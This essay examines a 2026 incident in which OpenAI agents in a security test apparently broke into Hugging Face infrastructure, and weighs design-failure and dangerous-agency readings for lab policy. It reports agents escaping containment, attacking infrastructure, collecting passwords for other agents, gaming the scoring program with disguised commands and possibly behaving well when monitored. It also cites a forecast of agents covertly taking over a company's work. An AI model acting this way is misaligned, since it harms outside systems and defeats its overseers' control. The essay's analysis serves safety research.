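Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Olle Häggström, replying in *Going rogue*, agrees and finds little to object to in the article's account of what happened. But he argues that a goal people gave a system can be just as dangerous as one it invented, and he calls the Hugging Face incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. He compares the agents to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing an order to make paperclips without limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes a similar point, that an AI can in some sense do what it was told and still be misaligned.

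Other writers see a failure of design and supervision. The mathematician Ann Dooms writes for the VUB, a university in Brussels, that the agents developed no malicious intentions and that OpenAI had scored their actions badly, failed to detect the undesirable ones and built a leaky test environment. She thinks that talking about the agents as if they were people protects these blunders from scrutiny and even wins OpenAI admiration. Salvaggio wrote an essay titled *Models Don't Go Rogue*, and a September 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise blamed human decisions and not a rogue AI. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, calls the rogue story a distraction.

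A middle position follows from the work of Millière and Buckner, who warn against inferring too much from either a model's training objective or its outputs. Agents trained to get high scores may still represent things other than scores, and an agent that writes about its "swarm" may not have any lasting loyalty to one. On this view, people can predict what agents will do by describing them as having goals, while still testing what is happening inside them.

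Some facts are hard to square with each of the stronger readings. If the agents were only maximising their own scores, it is unclear why many helped others when this did nothing for their own tasks, or why some risked failing so that the group could learn something. Supporters of the design reading can answer that OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, and OpenAI thinks the habit spread from that training. But this was hardly a coherent conspiracy either, because the agents got in one another's way, some quit, and the whole effort rested on a mistake about the scoring program. A more competent conspiracy might still begin the same way.

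### Where the readings recommend the same thing

| Decision | If design and supervision failed | If the agents showed dangerous agency |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Build properly isolated test environments | The same, but don't expect them to be enough |
| Permissions | Give agents only the access a task needs | The same |
| Incident reporting | Publish the harm and the managers' decisions | Publish the harm and the agents' reasoning |
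| Liability | Hold the company responsible | The same |
| Trust in behavioural tests | Trust tests that closely match real use | Allow for models that behave well because of the test |
| Training for values | Repair the scoring | Also check that the model's aims have changed |
| Pausing | Resume when the repairs work | Resume when there is evidence about the model itself |

Containment is the clearest case of agreement. Scientific American quotes Stephen Casper, who found the test environment poorly isolated and monitored, and Marius Hobbhahn, who said of companies that build AI, "You have to be able to contain it." Dooms and Häggström would agree with both. OpenAI says it is building more isolated environments and stronger barriers between its systems and the internet.

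The readings differ about how long this will work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that OpenAI's agents were uncontrollable. Both could be right, since the first claim is about future agents and the second is about the agents in July, but the lab should build the barriers now in either case.

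The answer also wouldn't change how a lab should set permissions. An agent that can't access a password can't pass it on, whether it would have done so because of a badly written scoring rule or out of loyalty to other agents. Salvaggio points out that designers control the conditions under which a model may act, even though they don't control every output. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or in tests.

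The sceptics in the worked example have reason to agree, because the July agents did real harm while pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them. Such harm, like ordinary accidents, counts against "tests only" even if the chance of dangerous lasting goals is 1%. If the safeguards stopped 70% of this harm, the sceptics would switch to "layered safeguards" once the harm added more than about 13 units to the expected loss from "tests only".

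On **incident reporting**, the two sides want different facts. METR and Redwood's investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour and motives. Nguyen and colleagues note that METR's report did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. They would start with what managers knew and decided, and they point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. A good report can cover both the agents and the managers. The cause could turn out to be in the model, the management or both, and METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

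People can report an AI incident without settling whether the system has goals. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, counts the case as an incident because an AI system directly caused harm. The entry's explanation is AI-generated, but the criterion is sensible and applies whether or not the agent has goals.

**Liability** produces the angriest arguments and, I think, the least real disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues describe the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, and they worry that investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did will end up building the company's defence. Kate Klonick likewise argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

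But the agency reading does not excuse a company. In many legal systems, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for the harm it does, whatever the tiger intended. If OpenAI's agents were dangerous in the way Häggström thinks, OpenAI had more reason to stop the test in June. Staff had seen early signs of the unusual behaviour more than six weeks before the attack, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI also accepts that some of those signs should have led to an earlier response. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and they can decide who ignored which warning without settling whether models have goals.

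### Where they part

How much a lab should **trust behavioural tests** depends on which reading it accepts. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during these security tasks. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. Someone who blames the design will find this reassuring because, on that view, the July agents were working under abnormal conditions, and a test that copies normal conditions is a fair guide to normal use.

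Someone who sees dangerous agency could reply, first, that a hundredfold drop does not eliminate the behaviour. If agents attacked infrastructure in one difficult task out of a thousand (an invented figure), the rate would fall to one in 100,000, and a company that ran a million such tasks a day would still see ten attacks daily. Second, the agents might behave better because the set-up looks monitored. In July they put much effort into what the scoring program would see. Cotra reports that about 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined contained commands disguised as other commands. These seemed to be small trials, and the disguises were aimed at a program, not a person, but people would have to rely on the same records.

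When training models for values, both sides would stop rewarding agents that cheat. Dooms says OpenAI needs a better way to calculate rewards and perhaps an entirely new way to develop agents. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken, and is training them to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them.

The two sides disagree about what happens next. If the cheating came from particular flaws in the scoring, OpenAI can find and correct them and expect the cheating to stop. But if the model has picked up a general aim of scoring well by any means, correcting the known flaws may only teach it to look for others, or to hide what it does. The lab would then need evidence from inside the model that the aim had changed. Getting that evidence is expensive, and existing methods are not very reliable, so it would help a great deal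 to know whether the lab needs it.

The two sides differ most over pausing, though both can support a short stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied in June and the alarm had counted as severe, the July attack might not have happened.

The dispute does affect when a lab should end a long pause. By late August, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment. Someone who blames leaky test environments would let the company resume once it had sealed them and shown that the monitoring worked. That is engineering work and might take a few months. Someone who thinks the next model could defeat the new barriers would ask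 for evidence about the model itself, and nobody knows how long that would take to produce.

In the worked example, the better choice depends on how much harm the safeguards prevent. At the 30.5% average, "layered safeguards" have a lower expected loss than "hold back" if they stop more than about 51% of the harm a dangerous model would do. The design reading implies that a competent lab can keep the share of harm stopped well above that threshold. On the agency reading, that share will fall with each more capable model, possibly without anyone noticing.

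So a lab has no reason to wait for an answer about goals before dealing with containment, permissions, reporting or its own liability. In the other three cases, it has reason to pay for an answer or to hedge. For example, it could repair the scoring now and fund a smaller project to find out whether the model's aims have changed.

### Is the dispute only about words?

Häggström and Buckley accept nearly the same facts and disagree about whether the word "rogue" applies, so that part of the dispute is about wording. But the two sides also seem to expect different results from a changed test or a more capable model, which would make part of the dispute factual.

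One test would give the same model security tasks that it can solve and let it give up without penalty. If the design reading is right, the model should almost stop attacking infrastructure, because the tasks are no longer impossible and it is not under pressure to finish them. It should not attack infrastructure in unrelated work either. If the agency reading is right, the attacks should become rarer in these tasks but return when something blocks the model in another kind of work, such as closing a company's accounts.

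In another experiment, researchers would convince the agents that the scoring program had accepted their answers. An agent that only wanted a high score should then stop collecting passwords for the group. If it continued, it would be pursuing something beyond its task, and its behavior would be harder to blame on the scoring. The July records can't settle this because the agents believed they had not yet passed.

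A lab could also check the reason for the hundredfold drop by keeping the public product's instructions and software but removing every sign that anyone will look at the results. If the agents still behaved well, the instructions probably caused the drop. If the attacks returned, the lab would know that it couldn't rely on good behaviour in tests. Someone who holds the middle position would expect the results to depend on each model's training, and would repeat all these tests on every new model.

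Predictions about more capable models are harder to check. Dooms and Nguyen and colleagues think a careful company can correct the causes, which suggests that such incidents should become rarer as companies improve their engineering. Cotra, by contrast, wrote at the end of August 2026 that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could then draw in newer models and gradually take control of the company's work. She also fears that the next group of agents may hide its activity better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

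The deadline for her forecast is around the end of February 2027. Seeing no incidents by then wouldn't refute it, because the forecast is about what agents could do, and they might have the ability but not use it, or use it without anyone noticing. A lab would learn more by having its models try this in a sealed copy of its own network, after both sides write down how far they expect the models to get.

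At present only the labs can run most of these tests on their newest models. Axios reports that the outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. In that time they discovered that Cotra's assumptions about the agents' motives were wrong, but they were studying records of what had already happened. To test the rival predictions, they would need OpenAI's permission to run the model again under changed conditions.
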